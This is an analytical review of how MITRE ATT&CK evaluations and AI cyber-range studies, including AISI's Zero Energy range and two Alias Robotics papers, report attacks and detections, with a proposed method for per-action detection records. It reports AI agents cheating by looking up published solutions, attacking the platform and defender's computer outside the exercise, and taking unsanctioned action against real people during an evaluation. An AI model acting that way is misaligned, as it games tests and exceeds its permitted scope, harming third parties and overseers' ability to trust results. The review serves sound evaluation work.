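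The calculation assumes that every computer would produce as many alerts as the test did, which is doubtful. Even the higher figure is a small expense for a company that has just lost 10,000 computers to ransomware. The main expense is the time people spend reading the alerts. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, points out that alert counts measure workload but not analyst time or the quality of an investigation. An analyst may deal with 200 alerts in a few minutes if the product has grouped them into two incidents.

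The gap persisted in the 2025 round, when Forrester found that some vendors generated only a handful of detections in each scenario and others generated hundreds. Many of these were of medium or low severity, and Forrester thinks the console may have hidden some of them. The vendors with few alerts had combined related alerts into single cases, so they had not necessarily seen less of the attack. Three of the 11 vendors blocked something in the protection test that consisted only of harmless activity.

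IT-Administrator recounted the 2025 data more strictly, including only tactic and technique detections that did not depend on a configuration change. Three of the 11 products detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps, but the median was 33 and the lowest score was 10. These totals combine two scenarios with very different results. The median score was 19 of 28 sub-steps in the Mustang Panda scenario but only 21 of 62 in the Scattered Spider scenario, which relied heavily on cloud services. One product detected 23 of the 28 and none of the 62.

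The same article reports 40 false alarms in total. The three products with almost perfect detection had none, while another product in the top third for detection had 12, and two with below-average detection had nine each. So a product can detect a lot without raising many false alarms, at least when its vendor knows what is coming. The false alarms came from harmless activity that MITRE had planted in the scenarios. An engineer at the security company Bitdefender, whom IT-Administrator cites, warns that this covers only some of the possible false alarms. The count also comes from a single test, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a product would raise in a normal week.

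### Limits of the data as evidence

MITRE runs one scripted attack against each product and may retest after configuration changes. If a product misses a sub-step because of a temporary fault, the result looks the same as a permanent gap. More detail about that one run might help explain the miss, but only repeated runs could show how often it happens. The script also covers only some of the ways to carry out each technique, and the archiving example shows how much can depend on which ones are chosen. Publishing more detail would not show how a product handles the methods that were not tested.

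Vendors know in advance which attacker MITRE will imitate, so they can prepare. According to CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results*, a summary by a vendor that took part in the 2020 round, 9% of all detections in that round came from configuration changes during the test. About two-thirds of these were technique detections, the highest category. Readers can exclude these detections, as IT-Administrator did, but they can't exclude the effects of preparation before the test, which MITRE could not publish because it happens inside the vendors' companies. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* sensibly argues that detecting an attack inspired by a known group should be the minimum for a security product.

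The problem comes from telling vendors too much too early, so more openness before the test would make it worse. The remedy is to keep the attacker's identity secret until the test is over. MITRE has apparently done this at least once, since CrowdStrike refers to both closed-book and open-book MITRE evaluations.

MITRE also gives no official interpretation of the results. Forrester's *Winning MITRE ATT&CK, Losing Sight Of Customers* quotes its statement that other organisations may analyse the results but that it does not endorse or validate their findings. In 2020 Trend Micro, a vendor, wrote that it understood this choice, which avoids arguments and allows for differences in how SOCs work, but that it was "a lot to put on buyers". Outside analysts have partly filled the gap, but they use different formulas, so a buyer who reads three analyses may get three different rankings. More raw data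 would not settle this, but it would help if MITRE published a few standard calculations, with the code, and let readers choose between them.

SE Labs plans a different solution for PIVOT. According to Poireault, analysts from Forrester and from Gartner, another market research firm, will examine the evidence before publication and add their own interpretation. This should give buyers a reading from neither the tester nor the vendors. But Shen and colleagues and Outkin and colleagues did their work without an invitation from MITRE, which they could not have done if only two firms had seen the evidence. It is unclear how much of PIVOT's evidence everyone else will get.

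Greater openness would help most with the problem of changing categories. MITRE could easily supply the missing mapping between the old and new ones. Releasing the raw logs that each product collected would be better still, because outsiders could regrade the old rounds under the current definitions and find out how much of the apparent progress since 2018 comes from the products. Shen and colleagues asked for the logs for a different reason, so that developers of new detection systems could test their systems on the same attacks as the established products.

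They also asked for the number of false alarms and for response times. MITRE has tracked false alarms since the 2024 round. In the rounds they studied, the "delayed" modifier did not show how long the delay was. Timestamps would fix this and would have given Outkin and colleagues some of the information they lacked. But the raw logs would reveal a good deal about how each product works. Many vendors have already stopped taking part, so demanding full logs might leave MITRE with better data on fewer products.

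## What AI intrusion studies publish about each step and its detection

Outside analysts could test vendors' claims against MITRE's results because MITRE had published a row for every sub-step. Researchers who run AI agents on a cyber range could publish similar rows, but their 2026 publications vary. AISI ran its hardest range, Zero Energy, with security software on but nobody reading the alerts. Two studies led by Alias Robotics, a Spanish cybersecurity company, put AI defenders on the network and recorded when the defenders noticed the attack. One of these studies also includes a table of techniques, their targets and whether each one worked, which lacks only a column for what the defences recorded to be a per-action detection record.

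### Zero Energy: endpoint protection with nobody watching

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz, it has three Active Directory forests, which are independent systems of Windows accounts and permissions, for the corporate, management and research networks. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the network has endpoint protection. AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps over five months. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

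Each agent started on a Linux computer with access to the network but no login details for it. It succeeded if it returned the correct password hash for the main administrator account of the research network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can sometimes log in with the hash itself. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to their public versions.

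GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The repeated runs make the outcome fairly secure, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs.

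The range had no SOC, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. The runs therefore show that the automated protection alone did not stop either Astra model from reaching the goal, but they do not show how much it detected. Zorz's summary of AISI's technical report covers the defences, the models' general approach, run times, costs and caveats, but gives no count of alerts or blocked actions.

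Blocked actions matter because an AI agent can read the error message and try something else, whereas the attack in MITRE's protection tests stops when it is blocked. A successful run may therefore contain dozens of blocks that would have given a staffed SOC hours of warning, and the published score would still be 12 out of 12. The score also does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed because the endpoint protection stopped it or because it never found a route.

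NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security operations centre. According to Diario TI, he thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. AISI says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection", as Mathur quotes it. Haigh's view is plausible, since an intruder who spends 15 hours on a network has many chances to set off an alarm. AISI could test it by publishing the time from the first action to the first alert in each of the 23 successful runs.

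A fault in the set-up also limits what such figures would mean. AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The runs therefore don't show whether the protection would have caught that earlier stage. According to Mathur, AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test starting positions both outside and inside it. The changes he lists do not include a SOC.

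AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no planned route, unlike AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones. Testers who plan a route can number its steps and report how many an agent completed, but without one they can count only the agent's own actions. AISI describes those actions as research, in which the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on protocol analysis and cryptography. This description conveys how capable the models are, but a defender could not use it to decide where to put a sensor.

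AISI separately monitored the agents' actions to keep them within the bounds of the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. It may have good reasons not to publish what it saw. The security company Irregular, for instance, left the technical details out of *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* because some of the flaws the model found may still be present in deployed systems.

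### Twenty attacks on AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker and an AI defender work on the same network at the same time. They mainly wanted to know whether investigators could still identify a hacking group by its methods if anyone could have an AI system copy those methods. This required measuring how visible the attacks were, so the study contains more about detection than most.

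The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told it to act as one of five state hacking groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and based its instructions on that group's page in ATT&CK. This resembles MITRE's emulation, but the attacker had no script. Each of the five attackers faced two defender models on two networks, for a total of 20 experiments.

One network imitated a technology company, with about 20 computers and few internal barriers. The other imitated a military exercise with two organisations, about 15 computers and strict separation between parts of the network. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers to run on their own computers. The defender could read the logs and alerts of the monitoring software, including the open-source Wazuh. It had 30 minutes to prepare,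 and the attack then lasted about five and a half hours.

For each experiment, the researchers published the time from the attacker's first action to the first detection, and what triggered that detection. The table groups these results by network and defender.

| Network and defender | Experiments with a measured detection | Time to first detection | Computers the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
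| Company, Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 2 to 8 |
| Company, alias2-mini | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 6 to 12 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 minutes | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 1 of 5 | 16 minutes | 0 to 2 |

The 13 measured detection times have a median of about 30 minutes and a maximum of about two hours. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a defender this quick would probably have had time to respond. But the detection times come from Opus 4.6, an older model tested on different networks. Most of those detections followed noisy network scanning or password guessing, so a quieter attacker could take longer to detect.

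Early detection did not guarantee a good result. In the experiment with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the attacker still took over all 12 computers, including the defender's own. On the military network, a defender that took 90 minutes to detect the attack lost nothing. Balassone and colleagues conclude that separating the parts of a network and changing default passwords in advance helped more than detecting the attack in real time.

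That conclusion fits the results, but a single time per experiment is a poor measure of detection. It shows when the defender could first respond, but not what happened next. The attacker may have set off ten more alerts on its way to the main server, or none. MITRE's data would be similarly limited if it included only the first sub-step each product detected. Some defenders also responded badly after detecting the attacker. One detected it after 21 minutes but caused five incidents itself by tightening security too aggressively, and another locked itself out of the network.

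The researchers also define "detection" inconsistently. In describing their method, they count an alert, a log entry or a response by the defender, but the heading of their results mentions only an alert or a response. A log entry by itself is only telemetry, so any of the 13 detection times based on log entries are too favourable to the defenders.

The defender never detected the attacker in four experiments, according to the table of detection times, or in three, according to the text. In one of them, the attacker took over the whole company network in 84 minutes. Readers can't tell whether Wazuh recorded nothing or raised alerts that the defending agent did not read. In another, on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses. Wazuh raised alerts for password guessing in other experiments, so it probably did in this one too, and the failure to detect the attack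 was probably the agent's.

A step-by-step record would be most useful for the later stages. In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attacker got control of the defenders' own tool for managing computers because nobody had changed its default password. Commands sent through that tool look like ordinary administration. A defender would want to know whether any of these commands stood out in the logs of the computers that received them, but the published detection times do not cover this.

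Balassone and colleagues also list the main techniques seen in each experiment in a table, with totals between 3 and 41. According to the text, attackers on the military network used 3 to 17 techniques, but the table has entries of 21 and 24. The researchers also write that no attacker used traditional evasion methods, yet several entries include interference with the monitoring software. If an attacker tampers with monitoring, missing alerts may be a result of the tampering.

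The outcome labels also need checking. An experiment counted as a compromise if the attacker gained control of the accounts system or at least three computers, and as defended if the attacker controlled no more than one computer. Two experiments ended with the attacker controlling two computers, which meets neither definition. The researchers counted the one on the company network as a win for the attacker, and the one on the military network as a marginal defence because the breach came after the defender's session had ended. These two judgements partly explain the "binary pattern" in the paper's summary, in which every attack on the company network succeeded and every attack on the military network failed. The general contrast between the networks would remain however these two experiments were labelled.

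Before publishing the data, the researchers asked the same language model to turn each experiment's raw logs into a timeline, a status for each computer and a list of techniques. A person then checked the result against the logs. This is a sensible way to handle hours of activity, but the reviewer may catch a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. The main text does not mention a public release of the logs, so readers have to rely on that check.

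Each combination of attacker, network and defender ran once, and Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that using a single attacker model limits how far they can generalise. Alias Robotics also makes one of the two defender models and the software that ran the agents. Its model did worse on the company network, losing 9.8 computers on average against 4.6 for Opus 4.6. The researchers still describe the two defenders as strategically equivalent because both lost every experiment there.

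### The same score for different reasons

Much the same team had tested AI defenders two months earlier. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI attacker's results on the same networks with and without a defender, and gave enough detail to show how an outcome score can give a defence undeserved credit.

The researchers ran some of their experiments on MHBench, an open-source platform for simulated networks. They planted flags, pieces of data that an attacker can collect only by breaking into the right computer, and gave the attacker 60 minutes to find them. The table shows the results on a network of 30 computers with Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender. The researchers define "defender success" as the share of the 30 flags that the attacker did not get.

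| Defence | Flags the attacker found | Defender success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | Not calculated |
| One defender, on a web server | 18 of 30 | 40% |
| One defender, on a database server | 20 of 30 | 33% |
| One defender, on an employee's computer | 21 of 30 | 30% |
| A defender on every computer | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| One defender with control of every computer | 0 of 30 | 100% |

The attacker found the same 20 flags with a defender on the database server as with no defender. It never reached that server, so the defender had nothing to detect. The 33% consists entirely of flags that the attacker also missed on an undefended network. MITRE's rule for crediting blocks avoids this problem.

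The defenders with the two perfect scores set the computers' firewalls to refuse connections, which made the servers unreachable. Unless they made exceptions for ordinary users, the company's staff and customers would have lost access too. A network that is switched off could get the same flag count as a well-defended one. MITRE guards against this with a protection test that contains only harmless activity.

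The other experiments used the same company and military networks as *Synthetic APTs*. Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers it found on the company network in 4 hours and 11 minutes. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took over only six in 12 hours and 9 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a 45% reduction. But an earlier undefended session had also ended with six computers taken over, which the researchers attribute to workstation crashes. With only two undefended sessions and one defended session, the difference could be due to the defender or to chance. The longer duration is better evidence that the defender slowed the attacker down.

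On the military network, the attacker controlled no computers in either defended session, so both scored 0 out of 15, but the records of what the defenders did are quite different. The Opus 4.6 defender found malware that the exercise's designers had left on the network and strengthened the firewalls before the attack. Within 32 minutes of the attacker's arrival, it was looking at 4,157 Wazuh alerts, and 16 minutes later it had blocked the attacker's address on the servers under attack.

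The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the internal network, while the attack took place on the external-facing servers. It wrote detection rules for Windows methods, but the attacker was using Linux tools. The attack failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues explain this clearly, but a reader with only the score would credit both defenders equally.

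The case also raises a doubt about the Opus 4.6 defender's score. If strong passwords alone stopped the attacker in one session, they may also have been the main obstacle in the other. The defender detected and blocked the attacker, but the attacker might have failed anyway.

The 4,157 alerts are also hard to interpret because they came at about 130 a minute, which suggests a few noisy activities repeated many times. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many of the attacker's methods Wazuh detected. Similarly, the Opus 4.6 defender on the company network detected 6,192 attempts to guess a password but lost the network to other methods.

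The researchers also say that alias2-mini detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times they give, about 20 minutes and about two hours, differ by a factor of six. Rounding may account for some of the discrepancy. Despite the faster detection, the attacker still controlled 11 computers, the same number as with no defender.

The most promising part of the paper is a table of 14 techniques, eight from an undefended company network and six from a military network defended by Opus 4.6. Each row gives the attacker's purpose, the matching ATT&CK technique, the tool, the target and the result. All eight on the company network succeeded. Of the six on the military network, one succeeded, one partly worked and four failed.

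A column for the defences' response would make this table more like MITRE's results. Without one, readers have to guess why a technique failed. According to the caption, the defender blocked all the attacker's techniques on the military network, but an attempt to guess a password also fails if the password is strong. MITRE would record that failure as "none", not as a block. A category for each row would also distinguish the network scan that Wazuh flagged from one that it only logged. The researchers had both sides' logs, and they published joint timelines of attacker and defender and a chain of 17 defensive actions. They would still have had to match each attacking action with the alerts it caused, which is hard when thousands arrive at once.

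Raw logs that help an analyst may also contain passwords and other secrets, so researchers would have to clean them before publication, even if the network is only a simulation. On the company network, the defender changed the administrators' passwords, and the monitoring system recorded the defender's commands. The attacker got into the monitoring system, read the new passwords in those records and took over the network.

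### Cheating in the tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating here broadly means that the agent reaches the goal, or appears to, by a route the testers did not intend to allow. The finding does not mean that every run involved cheating, and many of the successes may have been honest, but readers cannot tell which ones from the score alone.

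*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports an experiment in which a team of AI agents attacked Dante, a commercial training network with 27 flags, and collected 19 of them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues invalidated the run after finding that the agents had looked up published solutions, and could verify only 14 flags as the result of real attacks. The success rate fell from 70% to 52%, the same as a single agent's. Without the check, readers would have concluded that a team of agents does better than one.

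The researchers had to see what the agents had done to make the correction, so an outsider with only the total of 19 could not have made it. The same paper reports that some agents, when they got stuck, attacked things outside the exercise, such as the platform that ran the simulated network and the defender's computer, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions.

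Cheating would distort a record of detections as well as a score. An agent that finds the answer on a web page doesn't need to break into the computer that holds it, so the defences on that computer have nothing to detect. If the testers counted the run as a successful intrusion, its record would have few alerts, and readers might think the agent was stealthy or the security product weak. Researchers have to check for cheating before they publish detection figures.

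AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look up solutions during a run. But the misconfigured router shows that a test can go wrong without cheating. The models used an open path through the network, and AISI's review had missed the fault, according to Diario TI. AISI disclosed it with the results, so readers know that the attacker in the 12 out of 12 result started closer to the target than planned. If AISI had not found the fault, outsiders with access to the actions might have noticed that no run began with the computers on the edge of the network, but the score alone would have given them no reason to suspect a problem.

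A score that records only whether an agent reached its goal can miss the most important event in a run. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

When only the evaluators check for cheating, readers of a score have to accept their decisions about what counts as cheating and how many runs to examine. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the checks to them, because an institute with full access and the right tools can look more closely than an outsider who sees an edited record. AISI found the cheating itself, and it has released two open-source tools, Transect and Inspect Scout, that help evaluators follow an agent's work through long transcripts. But outsiders who have the rows of results can check a claim without suspecting anyone of dishonesty, as Shen and colleagues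 did with CrowdStrike's claim of 100% coverage.

### The studies compared

The table sets the AI studies beside the 2022 round of the MITRE evaluations.

| Study | What the researchers ran | Progress by step | Detection | What readers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | Three OpenAI models on one hardened network. Successes: 12 of 12, 11 of 11 and none | No planned steps to count. The score is whether the agent obtained the administrator's password hash | Endpoint protection on, no SOC. No alert figures in Zorz's summary | A post and a technical report |
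| Balassone and colleagues | 20 experiments, one for each combination of attacker, network and defender | Techniques listed for each experiment | One time and one trigger for each experiment | Tables, and timelines that an AI model drafted and a person checked |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | One attacker model on the same networks with and without AI defenders | 14 techniques on two networks, each with its result | Alert totals and detection times for some sessions | Tables, joint timelines and a chain of 17 defensive actions |
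| MITRE evaluations, 2022 | The same scripted attacks against 30 products | 109 sub-steps | A category for every applicable sub-step | Screenshots, detection criteria and a data file |

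## Building a per-action detection record from an AI agent's run

A per-action detection record combines the agent's transcript with the defences' logs. MITRE's testers write the attack in advance, so they know what each sub-step is and which technique it represents. An agent chooses its actions during the run, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each action was, which log entries belong to it, and whether those entries count as a detection. Mistakes here can make the defences look better or worse than they were.

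### Logging the agent's actions

Researchers can take most of the agent's side of the record from the transcript. Meridian Labs, which built the analysis tool Inspect Scout with AISI, stores each transcript with details including the model, any errors and any limit that ended the run, such as a cap on the amount of text the model could process.

One tool call may contain several actions. An agent can write a script that copies a file, creates an account and then tries 5,000 passwords. If researchers count the script as one action, the record can't show that the defences recorded the new account but not the copied file. If they count every password, nearly all the rows will be guesses. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that investigate intrusions, keeps two events apart if they have a different actor, target, time or effect on security, and merges log entries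 only if they describe the same event. This rule would give the copied file and the new account a row each. The guesses differ in time, so researchers would need a further rule, such as one row for each burst of guesses against the same account, with a count.

These decisions change the results. Wang and colleagues revised their reconstruction of one 2019 attack from nine actions to 13 without changing the logs. If three of the actions had raised alerts, the revision would have lowered the alert rate from 33% to 23%.

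The transcript contains the commands the agent sent, but not necessarily the programs those commands started on the target computer. A program may keep running after the tool call ends, and some agents work in teams that act at the same time. Researchers therefore need a recorder on every computer in the range to log each new process (a running program), its start time, the account it ran under, and the process that started it. The recorder should send its entries to another machine immediately, in case the agent takes control of the computer and deletes them.

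The recorder also has to be independent of the product under test. If researchers took their list of actions from the product's own logs, the list would omit every action the product missed, and the product would appear to have recorded everything. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find attacks in Windows logs, and takes its list of malicious events from detection rules. That is a practical way to score a search, but the list would probably omit any attack event that no rule describes, and a detection record is useful partly because it identifies such events.

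### Collecting telemetry, alerts and blocks

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, faced much the same task when they tested AI agents that adjust security settings. They protected a network of eight computers with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security product that includes EDR, and attacked the network with NodeZero, an automated tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. After each attack, their software collected NodeZero's log, Defender's detections and blocks, and the event logs on the Windows computers. They needed the local logs because Defender did not reliably forward every event to its central database.

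Security companies design these databases for analysts, who don't need to see the same warning 50 times. For one family of rules, Microsoft's database keeps only one event per process per hour, with the time of the first occurrence. If one process triggers such a rule 50 times in an hour, a researcher who counts the events could wrongly conclude that the rule detected one action and missed the other 49.

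Some blocks may be missing from the product's log. According to NodeZero's log, something prevented its software from running on 15 occasions. The product's log contained a block on the same computer within five minutes for 13 of them and nothing for the other two. Without NodeZero's log, the researchers would have taken those two for ordinary failures. Even the 13 matches are uncertain. The product sometimes logged hundreds of blocks during an attack of one or two hours, so a block within five minutes could be a coincidence.

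Researchers should therefore compare the agent's transcript with the defences' logs for every failed action. If the transcript shows that a program would not start and the defences logged nothing, the entry should be "failed, cause unknown". MITRE's rule would make it "none", which is fair to competing vendors but leaves out the possibility that the product stopped the attack.

### Synchronising the clocks

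Suppose an agent opens a shared folder at 10:05, according to the computer that stores the transcript. The file server's clock is three minutes slow, so the server logs the event at 10:02. Matching the logs by time would link the server's entry to whatever the agent did at 10:02.

All the computers in the range should take their time from the same source, and researchers should measure any remaining differences between their clocks at the start and end of each run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a clock to drift. Researchers can check for this by doing something harmless on each computer at a known time, such as creating an empty file, and comparing that time with the one in the logs.

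The record needs three timestamps for each detection: when the action happened, when the product recorded it, and when an alert appeared on an analyst's screen. The time between the action and the alert shows how long the agent could keep working before an analyst could respond to the alert.

### Matching alerts to actions

Prinos and Brush matched each NodeZero step to the product's log by computer and time, and allowed extra time for slow alerts and clock drift. A record for an AI agent could use the same method but try more exact evidence first:

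1. If the alert names a process, look for the action that started it, directly or through another program. Check the start time too, since computers reuse process numbers.
2. If the alert comes from a network sensor, compare the addresses and ports of the connection with those the agent used.
3. If neither works, look for actions on the same computer and under the same account within a set time.
4. If several actions fit, attach the alert to all of them and mark it as shared.
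5. If no action fits, keep the alert in a separate list.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a similar mixture, matching network alerts by connection and other alerts by event. Security products don't always supply the details needed for this matching. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) found that EDR alerts from one commercial SOC typically lacked addresses and ports, and that a single alert could cover several computers. The researchers split these alerts into one per computer, which makes matching easier but inflates the alert count unless the copies keep the original alert's ID number.

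Closeness in time is weak evidence that an alert detected an action. Suppose an agent acts once a minute and researchers accept any alert within ten minutes of an action. A single alert then matches ten actions, and a product that raised one alert every ten minutes for any reason would appear to detect everything. Prinos and Brush analysed about 207,000 defensive alerts from 20 attacks, which works out at 10 to 20 per computer per minute. At that rate, almost any action would have an alert close to it in time, which may partly explain why they matched 86% to 100% of the attack events in each test to some detection.

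A narrow time limit has the opposite fault. Prinos and Brush found no blocks from two of the product's rules within 60 seconds of a matching attack action, and the median gaps were between eight and 24 minutes. Hourly reporting may explain much of this. But they also found that ordinary Windows activity had triggered most of one rule's events. They attribute 69% of those events to one common Windows process in one passage and 89% in another, though the conclusion is the same. Researchers who matched events to attacks only by computer and time could have wrongly counted this activity as detections of the attacker.

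Even the process that ran a command does not always identify the agent behind it. In *Synthetic APTs*, attackers sent commands through the defenders' own management tool, so the process on the target computer belonged to that tool. To link such a command to the agent, researchers would need the tool's log of who sent it.

A single action may set off many alerts or share one alert with many other actions. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) gives the example of a directory scan, in which an attacker requests hundreds of thousands of web addresses to see which exist, whereas running commands on a web server may take only a few actions. An alert total would mostly reflect the scan, so it is better to report the number of actions with at least one alert alongside the number of separate alerts. Readers can then tell whether ten detected actions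 had ten alerts or shared one.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* treats unmatched alerts as benign, which is reasonable for a dataset whose attack events are already labeled. In a new run, an unmatched alert may be a false alarm, a late response to an earlier action, or evidence of an action that the researchers failed to log. If they call it a false alarm without checking, they can penalize the product twice, once for the supposed false alarm and once for the action it appears to have missed.

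### When the product acts by itself

Defender XDR can automatically restrict a user account or isolate a computer. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, it stopped NodeZero so early that several tests in a row produced almost no data. One cause was leftover alerts from earlier tests, which had raised the product's risk assessment of the computers. The researchers then added a step between tests to clear old alerts and release isolated computers.

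The component's behaviour also changed between two tests on the same network with the same configuration. It blocked 111 events on 18 May and 991 two days later. If researchers had tested one AI model on the first day and another on the second, they might have attributed this difference to the models.

Switching the component off would make the test cleaner but less like a real company's network, where it is on by default. Prinos and Brush recommend leaving it on and reporting its blocks separately from those caused by the researchers' own settings. Running the same short sequence of actions before and after each agent's run would also help, because a different response would show that something about the product had changed. Testing the models in random order would stop such changes from favouring one of them.

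### Labelling the actions and checking the labels

The agent's actions are not scripted, so someone has to assign a technique to each one after the run. NodeZero is a packaged tool, so Prinos and Brush could assign techniques to its events automatically. The agents on Zero Energy built some of their own tools, and no existing list matches those tools' events to techniques.

The people or models who label each action with a technique should work from the agent's commands and their effects, without seeing the alerts. Many alerts already name a technique, but copying it would make the product's description of every detected action correct by definition and leave actions that raised no alert without a label. Labelers should also be careful with the agent's comments. If an agent writes that it is checking a configuration file but copies the passwords in it, the label should describe the copying.

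A long run can contain too many actions for people to label by hand. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it infeasible to search every transcript by hand for cheating and used language models as reviewers.

Inspect Scout does this kind of work with "scanners", small programs that look for one thing in a transcript and return a structured answer. Some search for fixed patterns in the text. Others ask a language model a question, which according to AISI it can answer with yes or no, a number, or one or more categories. A scanner with ATT&CK's techniques as its categories could therefore draft the labels. Ready-made scanners find other information that a detection record needs, such as where the agent called a tool that didn't exist or refused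 to continue, since these failures are unrelated to the defences.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* advises researchers to read some transcripts before designing a scanner, then check a sample of the scanner's answers against human judgement. One person is enough to check questions with objective answers, but questions of judgement may need several. Assigning a technique to an action is a question of judgement, since people can reasonably disagree about whether the action was exploration or preparation for theft. Two people could label the same sample separately, and the researchers could publish how often the two agreed.

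Suppose reviewers check 200 labels and find ten wrong. The error rate is then about 5%, and probably between 3% and 9%, so a record with 2,000 rows would probably have 60 to 180 wrong labels. Errors at this rate may not matter for the overall detection rate, but they would for a technique with only 15 rows.

Part of the sample should come from the raw logs, not the draft, because someone who reads only the draft can correct a wrong row but is unlikely to notice a missing one. Balassone and colleagues had a person compare each model-written report with the logs and correct wrongly assigned techniques, but they don't publish how many corrections the person made. They cite an automated system that extracted techniques from written threat reports and scored 82% on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly added techniques. Those reports were easier material because they were written to explain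 the attack.

AISI's newer tool, Transect, is for people who need to follow a run closely. AISI says it helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. Transect seems better suited to disputed rows, while Inspect Scout can check thousands of transcripts for the same thing. Evaluators still need the matching stage with either tool.

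### How much log evidence is enough

To fill in the telemetry column, researchers have to decide when a log shows that an action took place. Wang and colleagues worked out the most detailed rules. They used software to generate logs of 56 attacks modelled on published reports. The logs contain 16.4 million entries and cover 523 attack actions. For each action, they listed the combinations of entries that would be enough to show that it took place.

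In one of the attacks, a program creates a file on a web server. The log entry for the new file identifies its creator only by a number, and another entry links that number to a program, so both are needed to show which program created the file. When all the logs were available, 70% of the actions that could be established from them needed at least two entries, and 63% could be established in more than one way.

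An action counts as supported if the available logs contain at least one complete combination. In Wang and colleagues' notation:

φ(S) = 1 if some accepted combination B is contained in S, and 0 otherwise

S is the set of available log entries. Extra entries don't count against the result, and an incomplete combination gets no credit. For repeated behaviour, such as a program that regularly contacts an outside server, the rule requires at least three contacts at roughly regular intervals over at least a minute, because a single contact doesn't show a pattern.

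The choice of rule considerably affects the score. Wang and colleagues scored the same reports from GPT-5.5, one of the AI investigators, in two ways. Its citations supported 41% of the actions when they had to include a complete combination, and 51% when a single related entry was enough. Two studies of AI attackers that used these different rules could report telemetry rates ten percentage points apart for that reason alone.

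The same rules can separate what the logs contain from what an investigator finds in them. GPT-6 Astra investigated cases with 340 attack actions in total. The logs contained enough evidence for 278 of these, Astra's searches returned enough for 210, and its reports cited enough for 134. So even a strong AI model that is looking for an attack can miss actions that have telemetry. If an AI defender is on the network during a run, the record could list its findings in a separate column.

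The rules establish only what happened. In the web server example, they show that a program created a file, but more evidence is needed to show that the file is malicious. The rules therefore suit the telemetry column, not the alert column. The generated logs are also probably tidier than those of a working network. Wang and colleagues ran their main comparisons on only ten of the 56 attacks.

MITRE can write its detection criteria before the test, but researchers testing an AI agent don't know its actions until it has taken them. If they write the criteria after looking at the product's logs, they may count whatever the product recorded as a detection. They could write criteria for common techniques in advance and have someone who has seen the transcript but not the logs write the rest.

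### Publishing the configuration

A detection rate applies to a product with the particular settings used in the test. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 basic settings in the endpoint part of Microsoft's product, and 100 on/off settings would allow about 10³⁰ configurations. Many rules can also run in a mode that records events without blocking them, so a run in this mode could produce plenty of telemetry and no blocks.

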